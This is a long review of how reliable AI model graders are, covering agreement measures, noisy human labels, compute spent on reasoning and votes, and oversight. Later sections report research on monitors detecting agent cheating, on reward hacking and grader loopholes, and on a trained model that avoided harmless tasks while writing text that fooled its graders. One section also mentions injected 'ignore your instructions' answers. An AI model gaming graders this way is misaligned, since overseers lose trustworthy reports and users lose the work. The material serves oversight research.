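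The number of effective votes is also a better guide to the spread of the votes than to their accuracy. In the example with easy and hard items, the same formula gives about 3.3 effective votes for 25 runs, yet their majority verdict was less accurate than a single run. A panel with two effective votes may be more or less accurate than one grader, depending on how many items most of its members get wrong.

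Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair on MNLI, with a correlation of 0.603, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models. A shared prompt can also mislead a whole panel. In one case, all five physics graders gave zero to fully correct answers because the prompt contained a false solution.

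Varying the prompt for one model has similar limits. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) prompted one model in three ways to classify speakers at city council meetings. The three methods were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

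When graders share errors, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. All nine of Kohli's models chose the same label on 319 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models had erred independently, such errors would have been extremely rare. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight graders provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. Agreement among repeated runs of one model can be even less reliable. In Bahuguna's study, when at least three quarters of Qwen's attempts at a science question gave the same answer, that answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

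## Is lower agreement with people always worse grading?

Lower agreement with people doesn't always mean worse grading. When agreement drops after a developer adds examples, reasoning or votes, the addition may have made the grader worse, but the drop could also come from faulty human marks, an unsuitable measure or chance. Sometimes the grader agrees less with people because its grades have become more accurate.

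### Noisy and contested labels

Random mistakes in human labels can't, on average, make an improved grader look worse. Suppose a grader gives the right pass/fail verdict with probability $a$, and the human label is wrong with probability $e$ whatever the grader does. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 10% of labels are wrong and a change raises the grader's accuracy from 80% to 85%, agreement rises from 74% to 78%. The label errors shrink the measured gain by a fifth but don't reverse it, and they shrink measured losses in the same way.

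The formula fails if people and the grader tend to make mistakes on the same items. It also assumes every item has a right verdict, which is doubtful for many qualities people rate. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* re-analysed human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (the short notes programmers attach to changes). Six people had rated 400 commit messages from 0 to 4 on how well each explained the reason for the change. The table compares GPT-4's agreement with theirs, using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works for any number of raters.

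| Spread of the six human marks | Share of messages | GPT-4 with the median of all six | People with each other | One person with the median of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One point | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two points or more | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On the most contested messages, GPT-4 scores 0.63 and people score 0.40, but only GPT-4 is compared with the median, which smooths out individual quirks. The last column gives people the same benefit. Against this matched baseline, GPT-4's lead shrinks to 0.06, which chance could explain. Across all items, the best grader from each original study scored below the matched baseline on every quality, although the gap for readability was not statistically significant.

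Even with a matched baseline, a grader can still look misleadingly good beside human raters. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still led the human raters by 0.43 in agreement. The team then put one of the three human raters in the grader's place and called a summary contested if the other two disagreed. That person led by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python ones. Selecting items because certain raters disagree lowers those raters' measured agreement, so almost any grader not used in the selection looks good by comparison.

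A developer who tests only contested items could therefore mistake an effect of how the items were selected for good or bad grading. But contested labels don't explain every loss. The same team tested SE-Jury, which combines several grading strategies run on one model. They used a score that gives contested items little weight, with 0 for random marking and 1 for a typical human rater. For explaining the reason for a change, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.62 alone and 0.05 as part of SE-Jury. The strategies may suit this task badly, so the drop doesn't show that combining verdicts is harmful in itself.

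The choice of human baseline also matters for exam marks. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked independently. The two human totals differed by 2.61 marks out of 35 on average, while GPT-5.5's total differed from their average by 2.43. This comparison favours GPT-5.5 because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. When the team compared GPT-5.5 with a single human grader on equal terms, its error was 0.19 marks larger, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.41.

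Two groups of people can also be consistent among themselves and still rate by different standards. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had Qwen 2.5 models rate the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval, which three experts and five crowdworkers had also rated. The largest model's ratings correlated on average at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not rating at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did.

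As the models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, their average correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while their correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings stayed below 0.06. A researcher with only the crowdworkers' ratings would have concluded that a much larger model was no better at grading. The cause of this difference is unclear, partly because the experts saw each other's first-round ratings before giving their final ones and the crowdworkers did not.

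Disputed human labels are most likely to matter for studies of summaries, essays and other open-ended work. They can't explain the losses Laddha and colleagues found, because a program supplied the correct verdicts. They are also unlikely to explain the MT-Bench results of Wang and colleagues, who kept only pairs on which all the human judges agreed.

### The measure and the scale

A measure of agreement can mislead even when the human marks are sound. The grading-scale study by Li, Zhao and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to compare the students' average ratings with the models' on each of its three scales. An ICC of 1 means the ratings are identical. The ICC falls if one group is consistently more generous, or if the gaps between the groups are large compared with the differences between items.

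| Scale | ICC | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the ICC by 0.048, about as much as many of the effects attributed to examples or reasoning. The best scale varied by task. On MT-Bench answers, 0–10 gave the highest ICC and 0–100 the lowest, though each task had only 25 items. If a developer adds reasoning and changes the scale at the same time, either change could be the cause of a drop in agreement.

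The same study shows how much the choice of measure matters. On the 0–5 scale, the average error was about 10% both for grading news summaries and for judging sentence similarity, but the ICC was 0.58 for the summaries and 0.91 for the sentences. The summaries probably differed less in quality, so errors of the same size obscured more of the differences between them.

Absolute error can also rise or fall depending on whether a change offsets an existing bias. Habibullah and colleagues told graders to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and give no partial credit for code that doesn't run. This increased the error of all 17 open-weight models on the computer vision exam, but reduced the error of seven on a machine learning exam from another course. Most of the models had been too generous on the second exam, so the harsh instruction partly corrected them.

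An instruction to be lenient produced the opposite pattern for GPT-5.4. Its average error fell from 4.69 to 2.69 marks on the computer vision exam but rose from 4.30 to 8.30 on the machine learning exam, which has a longer scale. Neither change shows that GPT-5.4 became better or worse at telling good work from bad. In the essay study by Yeadon and colleagues, exemplars likewise cut the error without improving the ranking. One check is to estimate the grader's average bias on separate items, subtract it from each mark, and see how much of the change in error remains.

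Chance-corrected measures can also swing on a few cases when one verdict is rare, as in the earlier example of coding agents. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to judge a chatbot's responses in several languages. One question was whether the chatbot had refused to answer. On requests for things like financial advice, where refusals were extremely rare, the graders' agreement with each other was:

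| Language | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.77% | 0.40 |
| Arabic | 99.77% | 0.60 |
| Telugu | 99.19% | 0.05 |

Raw agreement hardly differs, but alpha ranges from near zero to moderate. The team compared graders with each other rather than with people, but the calculation is the same. Rare verdicts did not explain every low alpha. The graders agreed 74% of the time on whether the English responses were safe, yet alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 had labeled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

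*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging a grader's accuracy on the two kinds of item when the correct verdicts are known. If half the responses are violations, a grader that catches 80% of violations and clears 95% of acceptable responses has an accuracy of 87.5% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. If only 2% are violations, the same grader's accuracy rises to 94.7% while its kappa falls to 0.36. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 80% and 95%, is 87.5% in both cases.

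Rare verdicts are therefore a bigger problem for comparisons between datasets than for before-and-after tests on the same items. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench but by only 10.4 on RewardBench. If reasoning appears to hurt grading on one benchmark and help it on another, both results should be reported with the same measure.

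### Chance

Many tests of graders are too small to detect the effects they report. If a grader agrees with people on 84% of 200 items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{200}} \approx 0.026$$

The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 79% to 89%. A drop to 82% is a difference of only four items.

A paired test is more informative because it uses only the items whose verdict changed. Suppose the drop came from 12 verdicts that became wrong and eight that became right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. Even if only four verdicts changed and all became wrong, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. If an added step changes 10% of verdicts and causes a net loss of two percentage points, a paired test needs about 2,000 items for an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

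Olvet, Kruidering and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments*, had GPT-4o mark medical students' written exam answers. For one question with about 160 answers, they added a model answer to the rubric, which they call counterproductive. Quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.64 to 0.54, but the 95% intervals overlap, and exact agreement fell only from 63% to 61%, about three answers. Larger gaps between the marks also became more common, so the loss may be real, but one question is weak evidence.

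Chance is unlikely to explain the largest losses. The tests by Laddha and colleagues had a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, so Phi-4's 2.4-point drop is far too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues found that Llama lost 6.6 points by explaining first, which is also well beyond chance over 2,985 pairs. The small declines after a few extra votes or examples are much more doubtful.

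Most published margins of error also cover only the choice of items, not variation between runs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial grader that returns a verdict and probabilities without writing any text. When JEV judged the same 350 comparisons twice, seven of its verdicts changed, although the number it got right changed by only one. A grader that writes long reasoning with random sampling may vary much more.

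### Missing and misread verdicts

Some apparent grading errors occur because the grader is cut off before it states a verdict or states it in the wrong format. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) allowed graders 512 tokens for their reasoning and score. Some ran out before giving a score, while others wrote "high" or "7–8" instead of a single number.

How researchers count unfinished outputs can determine whether reasoning appears to help. Suppose a grader is right 88% of the time without reasoning. With reasoning, it is right on 90% of the items it finishes but runs out of tokens on 5% of all items. Counting the unfinished outputs as errors gives 85.5%, so reasoning seems harmful. Excluding them gives 90%, so reasoning seems helpful, but that figure may overstate the grader's accuracy because it is more likely to run out of tokens on hard items. Either way, the remedy may be a higher token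 limit rather than less reasoning.

Truncation can be very common when the token limit is small. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) tested reasoning models on ordinary questions. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, 78% to 100% of responses were unfinished, and all of these counted as wrong. However, truncation doesn't explain the loss for Phi-4. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, Phi-4 gave readable verdicts 99.98% of the time with the short limit and every time with the long one.

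Software can also misread a clear verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the program reading the grader's output searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT", and a model with 1.5 billion parameters appeared to answer every trivia question correctly. The impossible score exposed the mistake, but a bug that affected only 3% of verdicts would be easy to miss.

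A grader's written assessment can also contradict the mark it gives. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations for work that received zero in two of their runs with the harsh instruction. In 20% of these cases in one run and 43% in the other, the explanation listed partial credit that the student had earned. The assessment in those cases may have been reasonable even though the recorded mark was wrong.

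### When the people are wrong

Reasoning could lower a model's agreement with human markers by helping it find flaws they missed. In Olvet and colleagues' study, one faculty member marked all the answers to each question. At least two faculty members then reviewed every answer that GPT-4o had marked differently and decided which mark was right.

The original markers had sometimes been too generous, giving credit for statements that were true but did not answer the question. On one question, GPT-4o gave four students zero, while the faculty marker had given only two students zero, and the reviewers agreed with GPT-4o. On another question, six new disagreements appeared in the last round, and five were faculty errors.

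This review could still have favoured GPT-4o. The reviewers read its explanations, which may have persuaded them, and they did not check answers where GPT-4o and the faculty had made the same mistake. The team also rewrote the rubrics as it corrected the marks, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the rise in agreement over the three rounds.

Li, Miao and colleagues used a stronger check. They compared JEV with GPT-6 Astra, which reasons before answering. A team member then re-marked the items that either grader had apparently got wrong, without seeing the original labels or the graders' verdicts. On 240 answers from HaluEval, which tests whether answers match the evidence provided, the corrections reversed the ranking of the two graders. The first column is derived from the published error counts.

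| Grader | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 98.3% |

Both graders disagreed with the original labels on 26 of the same answers, and in 24 of those cases the evidence did not support the label. Measured against the faulty labels, a grader that reasons looked slightly worse than one that writes nothing. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't measure the effect of reasoning itself, but it shows that faulty labels can make a better grader look worse.

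Re-marking doesn't always overturn the labels. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, JEV and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on 69 items. Re-marking supported GPT-6 Astra on 57 and JEV on one, and was inconclusive on 11, so JEV's lower score on JudgeBench reflected real mistakes.

When an answer is checkable, a known result or a blinded expert can show whether the grader or the people were right. Better judgement therefore can't explain losses like Qwen2.5-3B's in the SLMJury study, where the grader accepted wrong final answers.

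Graders can agree that an answer has a flaw and still disagree about how many marks it should lose. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model often found real mistakes in students' proofs but penalised them more harshly than the teaching assistants did. An expert can confirm that a step is wrong, but whether the error is major or minor depends partly on the course's standard. The model also marked some students down for not following the instructor's approach, which is harder to defend.

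Experts can't settle disagreements about taste in the same way. If one group prefers concise summaries and another prefers detailed ones, asking a third group only reveals what the third group prefers. A grader meant to predict a particular group's choices is worse if it agrees with that group less, however good its reasons are. DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-Reasoning's lower agreement with raters on summaries may therefore mean that they predict those raters less well, but it doesn't show that they assess summaries less well.

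### Testing whether more made it worse

A sound test would run the same grader on the same items with and without one addition, keeping the instructions, scale and output format fixed. A test of thinking budgets would include several budgets, each with enough room for a final verdict. The grader would judge each item several times per setting, and detecting the small effects common in this field would take around 2,000 items. The researchers would choose the main measure before seeing the results and report unreadable outputs separately from wrong verdicts.

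Researchers testing whether a model's grading got worse would report the average bias and the rank order as well as the error when marks are on a scale. They would also name the group of people whose judgement is the standard, publish each person's marks, and measure how well one person's marks predict the rest. If the model's agreement with these people fell only where they disagreed with each other, the evidence that its grading got worse would be weak.

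To find out whether added demonstrations or sampled reasoning made a pass/fail grader worse, experts need to re-mark only the items whose verdicts changed, such as 200 out of 2,000. Where the verdict stayed the same, a wrong human label affects both accuracy figures equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The experts should re-mark without seeing the grader's verdicts or reasoning, since a well-written argument for the wrong verdict might persuade them too.

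## What does this mean for spending more compute on oversight?

As AI systems become more capable, people will find it harder to check their work directly. One hope is that people can oversee these systems through model graders, and make the graders more accurate by giving them more inference compute. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this aim, with weaker models that people trust monitoring stronger models that they may not trust.

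Extra compute removes only some of the errors that matter for oversight. It corrects mistakes that vary between runs and catches faulty steps that a quick verdict misses, but it can't supply evidence the grader never received or show how strict a particular group of people would be. Most of the error left after repeated grading recurs on every run, and recurring errors do the most harm when the grader's marks are used to train another model.

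### Favourable evidence from monitoring

A monitor is a grader that reads a record of what an AI agent did and predicts something about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of how well monitors do this, covering 24 environments. In some of them, the researchers changed the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect the change's influence from the agent's reasoning.

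Reasoning models were better monitors at higher effort, and larger, more capable models were generally better monitors than smaller ones. When the monitored agent was o4-mini, extra effort improved the monitor faster if it could read o4-mini's chain of thought than if it saw only actions and answers.

Developers can also spend the compute on the agent. Agents that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and a small model at high reasoning effort could roughly match the performance of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this takes a "monitorability tax". Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped, mainly when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the replies.

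These results are encouraging, but monitoring worked very poorly on one evaluation of sycophancy, where a model changes its behaviour to please the user. The tests also measure only how well monitors read agents' records, not what happens when an agent is trained against the monitor. OpenAI has since released datasets and code from this work, and plans to report monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models.

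### Why repeated errors are worse in selection and training

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's mark into three parts:

$$\text{mark} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Here, bias depends on features of the answer, such as its length or a claim that it is correct.

Suppose 1% of answers have a feature that always earns full marks, whatever the answer's quality. If a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest mark, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 has the feature. With 500 answers, the chance is 99%. Grading each answer again doesn't help, because the feature earns full marks every time. If the grader instead gave full marks by accident on 1% of gradings, averaging several gradings of each answer would remove most of the problem.

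*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simple version of this selection problem. A model produces several numerical answers, and the grader favours those closest to its own value, which may differ from the true one. Sampling more answers keeps reducing the error if the two values are close, but if they are far apart, there is a best number of samples, beyond which the error can grow. The paper also reports a best number of samples in experiments where small language models solved school maths problems and another model graded the solutions.

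For example, suppose the true value is 10, the model's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, and the grader picks the answer closest to 12. The expected squared error is 2 with one answer. It falls to about 0.5 with five, because picking higher answers offsets the model's tendency to answer too low. With 100 answers the error rises above 2, and it approaches 4 as adding more answers brings the picks closer to 12.

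Training can tolerate a lot of random error, because errors that favour no particular kind of answer partly cancel over many updates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a checker's quality by how far it departs from random guessing:

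$$J = 1 - \text{false accept rate} - \text{false reject rate}$$

In theory, a model learns more slowly as $J$ falls towards zero, and learns the wrong thing once $J$ is negative. In practice, training can collapse while $J$ is still positive, as Llama 3.1 8B's did with 30% of rewards flipped ($J = 0.4$).

Repeated errors have less predictable effects. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers that always gave the wrong reward to answers with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed down, stopped improving or collapsed, so the outcome is hard to predict from a checker's overall error rate. A model can learn to write answers with a property that the checker favours, but it can't choose which questions have flipped rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that its controlled tests with random errors do not cover persistent blind spots.

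A model also has to find a grader's blind spot before it can exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), one grader accepted every answer that did not put its final result in a box. In one run, the model began to exploit this at step 150 of 300, after the grader had accepted about 300 such answers. In another run, where the researchers had not seeded the model with the loophole, it wrote only five such answers out of 76,800 and never began to exploit the grader. A grader can therefore look safe only because the model hasn't yet found its weakness.

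### Training against graders that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader that reasons gives a better training reward. They treated one large reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen 3 graders to reproduce its marks from 0 to 9. Some of these graders gave a mark immediately, while others first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning.

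The small graders then supplied the rewards for training Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B on about 117,000 prompts, for up to 1,200 steps. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained models' answers to 1,000 other prompts. The table shows how closely the small graders agreed with GPT-OSS-120B before this training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Small grader | Reasoning tokens per mark | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's marks for the trained models |
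|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B with rubrics | None | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, low effort | 43 | 0.799 | Fell most among the reasoning settings |
| Qwen3-8B, medium effort | 200 | 0.860 | Better than at low effort |
| Qwen3-8B, high effort | 982 | 0.893 | Kept rising |

In nearly every case, the small grader's own marks ended up close to the maximum of 9. Larger graders without reasoning only delayed the decline in GPT-OSS-120B's marks. Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers also predicted training results poorly, since the 14B grader with rubrics agreed with it slightly more than the high-effort grader did.

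More reasoning worked, as measured by GPT-OSS-120B's scores. But the team read the outputs of a Llama model trained with a 4B reasoning grader and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. In over 100 outputs, it consistently avoided harmless requests and added text that persuaded graders this was the right response.

GPT-OSS-120B accepted these outputs even at high reasoning effort. Its instructions already warned against manipulative answers, and several attempts to strengthen them did not help. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, the grader for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a Llama model trained with a pairwise reasoning grader scored 86.2% on them, also with manipulative outputs.

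One plausible explanation is that imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning taught the small graders to miss some of the same flaws it misses. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation stage, the trained models fooled only the small graders, and GPT-OSS-120B gave them lower marks. The exploit was also less successful in the models trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But the experiment shows that extra reasoning can make a grader agree more with a stronger one while both reward useless answers. The reasoning grader also needed as many GPUs as the training itself.

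### Reasoning only where it pays

The gains from thinking depend on the task, so a developer could save compute by having the grader think only in some cases. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to do this called Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing, or RACER. For each pair of answers, a small neural network takes a numerical summary of the question and both answers, and selects whether the grader gives a quick verdict or reasons first.

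The basic version learns a routing rule $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the chosen mode gives the right verdict and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the number of tokens used relative to a quick verdict, which counts as 1, and $C$ is the average budget. The solution in effect sets a minimum gain in accuracy per extra unit of compute and uses reasoning where the expected gain meets it.

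A router can exceed its compute budget when the items change. In one of the training sets, a reasoned verdict took 3.4 times as much compute as a quick one, so a router with an average budget of twice the compute of a quick verdict could use reasoning on about 42% of pairs. In the test set, the ratio was 4.7, and using reasoning on 42% of those pairs would take an average of about 2.5 times the compute of a quick verdict.

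RACER therefore optimises for the worst case among datasets similar to the training data:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tilde\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[c] \le C$$

Each $\tilde\rho$ is a reweighted version of the training data within a fixed distance of the original. RACER gives more weight to wrong verdicts when it estimates accuracy, and to expensive pairs when it estimates cost. In the test with the 3.4 and 4.7 ratios, a version that reweighted the data only when estimating cost stayed within budget but was less accurate than the basic version.

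On data like its training data, RACER matched or beat reasoning on every pair with about half the compute. Across three other benchmarks, with a budget of 4, its accuracy was 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% for Qwen 3 graders with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 71.6%, 84.7% and 88.9% for the best competing routers.

Routing avoids wasted reasoning and some of the errors that reasoning introduces. It can't help when the judge is wrong both with and without reasoning, as it probably would be on many of the manipulative outputs in the training experiment. RACER's worst case covers only reweighted versions of the pairs it was trained on, so it doesn't protect against a new kind of exploit.

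### Fitting marks to the human scale

If a grader ranks answers well but uses the scale differently from people, a developer can correct its marks afterwards. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models mark 1,000 essays by American school students on a scale of 1 to 6. The best model's quadratic weighted kappa was 0.604, while the published figure for agreement between people on this dataset is 0.745.

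Using more tokens did not reliably help. Gemma-4-31B wrote 62 tokens per essay and reached a QWK of 0.578, while Kimi-K2.6 wrote 1,862 and reached 0.493. All the models avoided extreme marks, giving 2, 3 or 4 to 97% of essays, compared with 85% for people. Combining models did not correct this shared tendency, and the median mark of the three best models had a QWK of 0.594.

Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to learn new cut-points, the boundaries at which a model's output becomes a 2, a 3 and so on. They also tried adding essay length, because people gave longer essays much higher marks than the models did. The table shows the average QWK on the remaining essays.

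| Method | QWK |
|---|---|
| Best model, no correction | 0.575 |
| Best model with new cut-points | 0.538 |
| Mean of the three best models with new cut-points | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 |
| Mean of the three best models, plus length | 0.758 |

The combined method reached 0.716 with only 25 human-marked essays. It averaged 0.74 on essay topics it had not seen, but did worse than the uncorrected model on the topic with the longest essays.

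Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration limits these graders more than model capacity does, but new cut-points alone achieved little. Most of the gain came from adding length, which is extra information and doesn't correct the scale. A more capable grader may also need less correction. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 without any, though on only 50 essays (95% interval 0.588 to 0.853).

The length correction is also risky outside this setting. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in decisions with serious consequences, because it may reproduce a habit of the human markers rather than measure good writing. If the correction were used as a training reward, it would teach a model to write longer essays.

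### Passing uncertain cases to people

Disagreement between repeated gradings can show which cases need human review. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B mark each short science answer ten times. The system kept the mark if enough runs agreed and otherwise sent the answer to a person. The strictest threshold required all ten runs to agree.

| Marking scheme | Threshold | Answers the model marked | Accuracy on those answers |
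|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Loosest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Correct or incorrect | Strictest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | Loosest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | Strictest | 54.0% | 64.1% |

These figures imply that on the two-way scheme, the model was right on only about 52% of the extra answers deferred at the strictest threshold, so those were sensible answers to defer. But wrong marks fell only from 22% of all answers at the loosest threshold to 16% at the strictest, so all ten runs agreed on nearly three quarters of the errors.

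Deferral corrects errors only when the grader shows uncertainty, so it misses those the grader makes confidently. The model rejected over 90% of crude attacks, such as answers that told it to ignore its instructions, but those attacks were fixed phrases. Answers that have evolved through training against a grader are a much harder test. An overseer should therefore also send people a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

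### Training on inferred human reasoning

Graders may also misjudge work because human marks rarely come with reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct those reasons. They had a reasoning model assess each item up to 16 times and kept the first reasoning that reached the human mark. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter grader on the reasoning and the marks.

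Across eight rating tasks, the grader's average rank correlation with people (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the marks alone left it at 0.191, so the gain came from the reasoning. But on one task, rating how engaging short stories were, the correlation fell from 0.275 to 0.048. The team suggests that this task had too few good examples.

The team also used the reasoning to write clearer marking guidelines for four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. With these guidelines, the models' average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.316 to 0.361. On story engagement it rose from 0.303 to 0.380, which suggests that the reasoning for this task was useful even though training on it made grading worse.

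This method addresses bias more directly than extra votes do, because human marks determine which reasoning the grader learns from. But a matching mark is weak evidence that the model reasoned as the person did. With five possible marks, 16 random guesses would include at least one match 97% of the time. Some of the reasoning may therefore be a justification that happened to end in the right mark. Such reasoning can still be useful for training, but it does not explain why people gave the marks they did.

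### A procedure for overseers

An overseer can find out how much compute is worth buying by testing it on human-marked items:

1. Collect answers like those the grader will see, and keep each task type separate, such as checking proofs, rating essays or spotting omissions. Have several people mark each answer without seeing the grader's verdict. Set aside half of the items.
2. Measure agreement for a quick verdict with a clear rubric and no examples.
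3. Change one thing at a time, in steps. Try one, three and five examples, then return to the starting prompt and try low, medium and high thinking budgets, then three, five and nine gradings. Record the cost of each step as well as the agreement.
4. Stop where agreement stops rising by more than a minimum gain chosen in advance, after checking one further step in case chance caused the pause. Small gains can take around 2,000 items to detect.
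5. Combine the chosen settings and test them once on the items set aside. The settings may interact, and tuning on a few items can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grader whose developers tuned it on 15 items until it agreed with human labels on 80% of them. It agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the items outside the tuning set.
6. If the grader supplies a training reward or picks from many answers, have people regularly mark a sample of its highest-scoring answers. Pause if the grader's marks keep rising while theirs do not.
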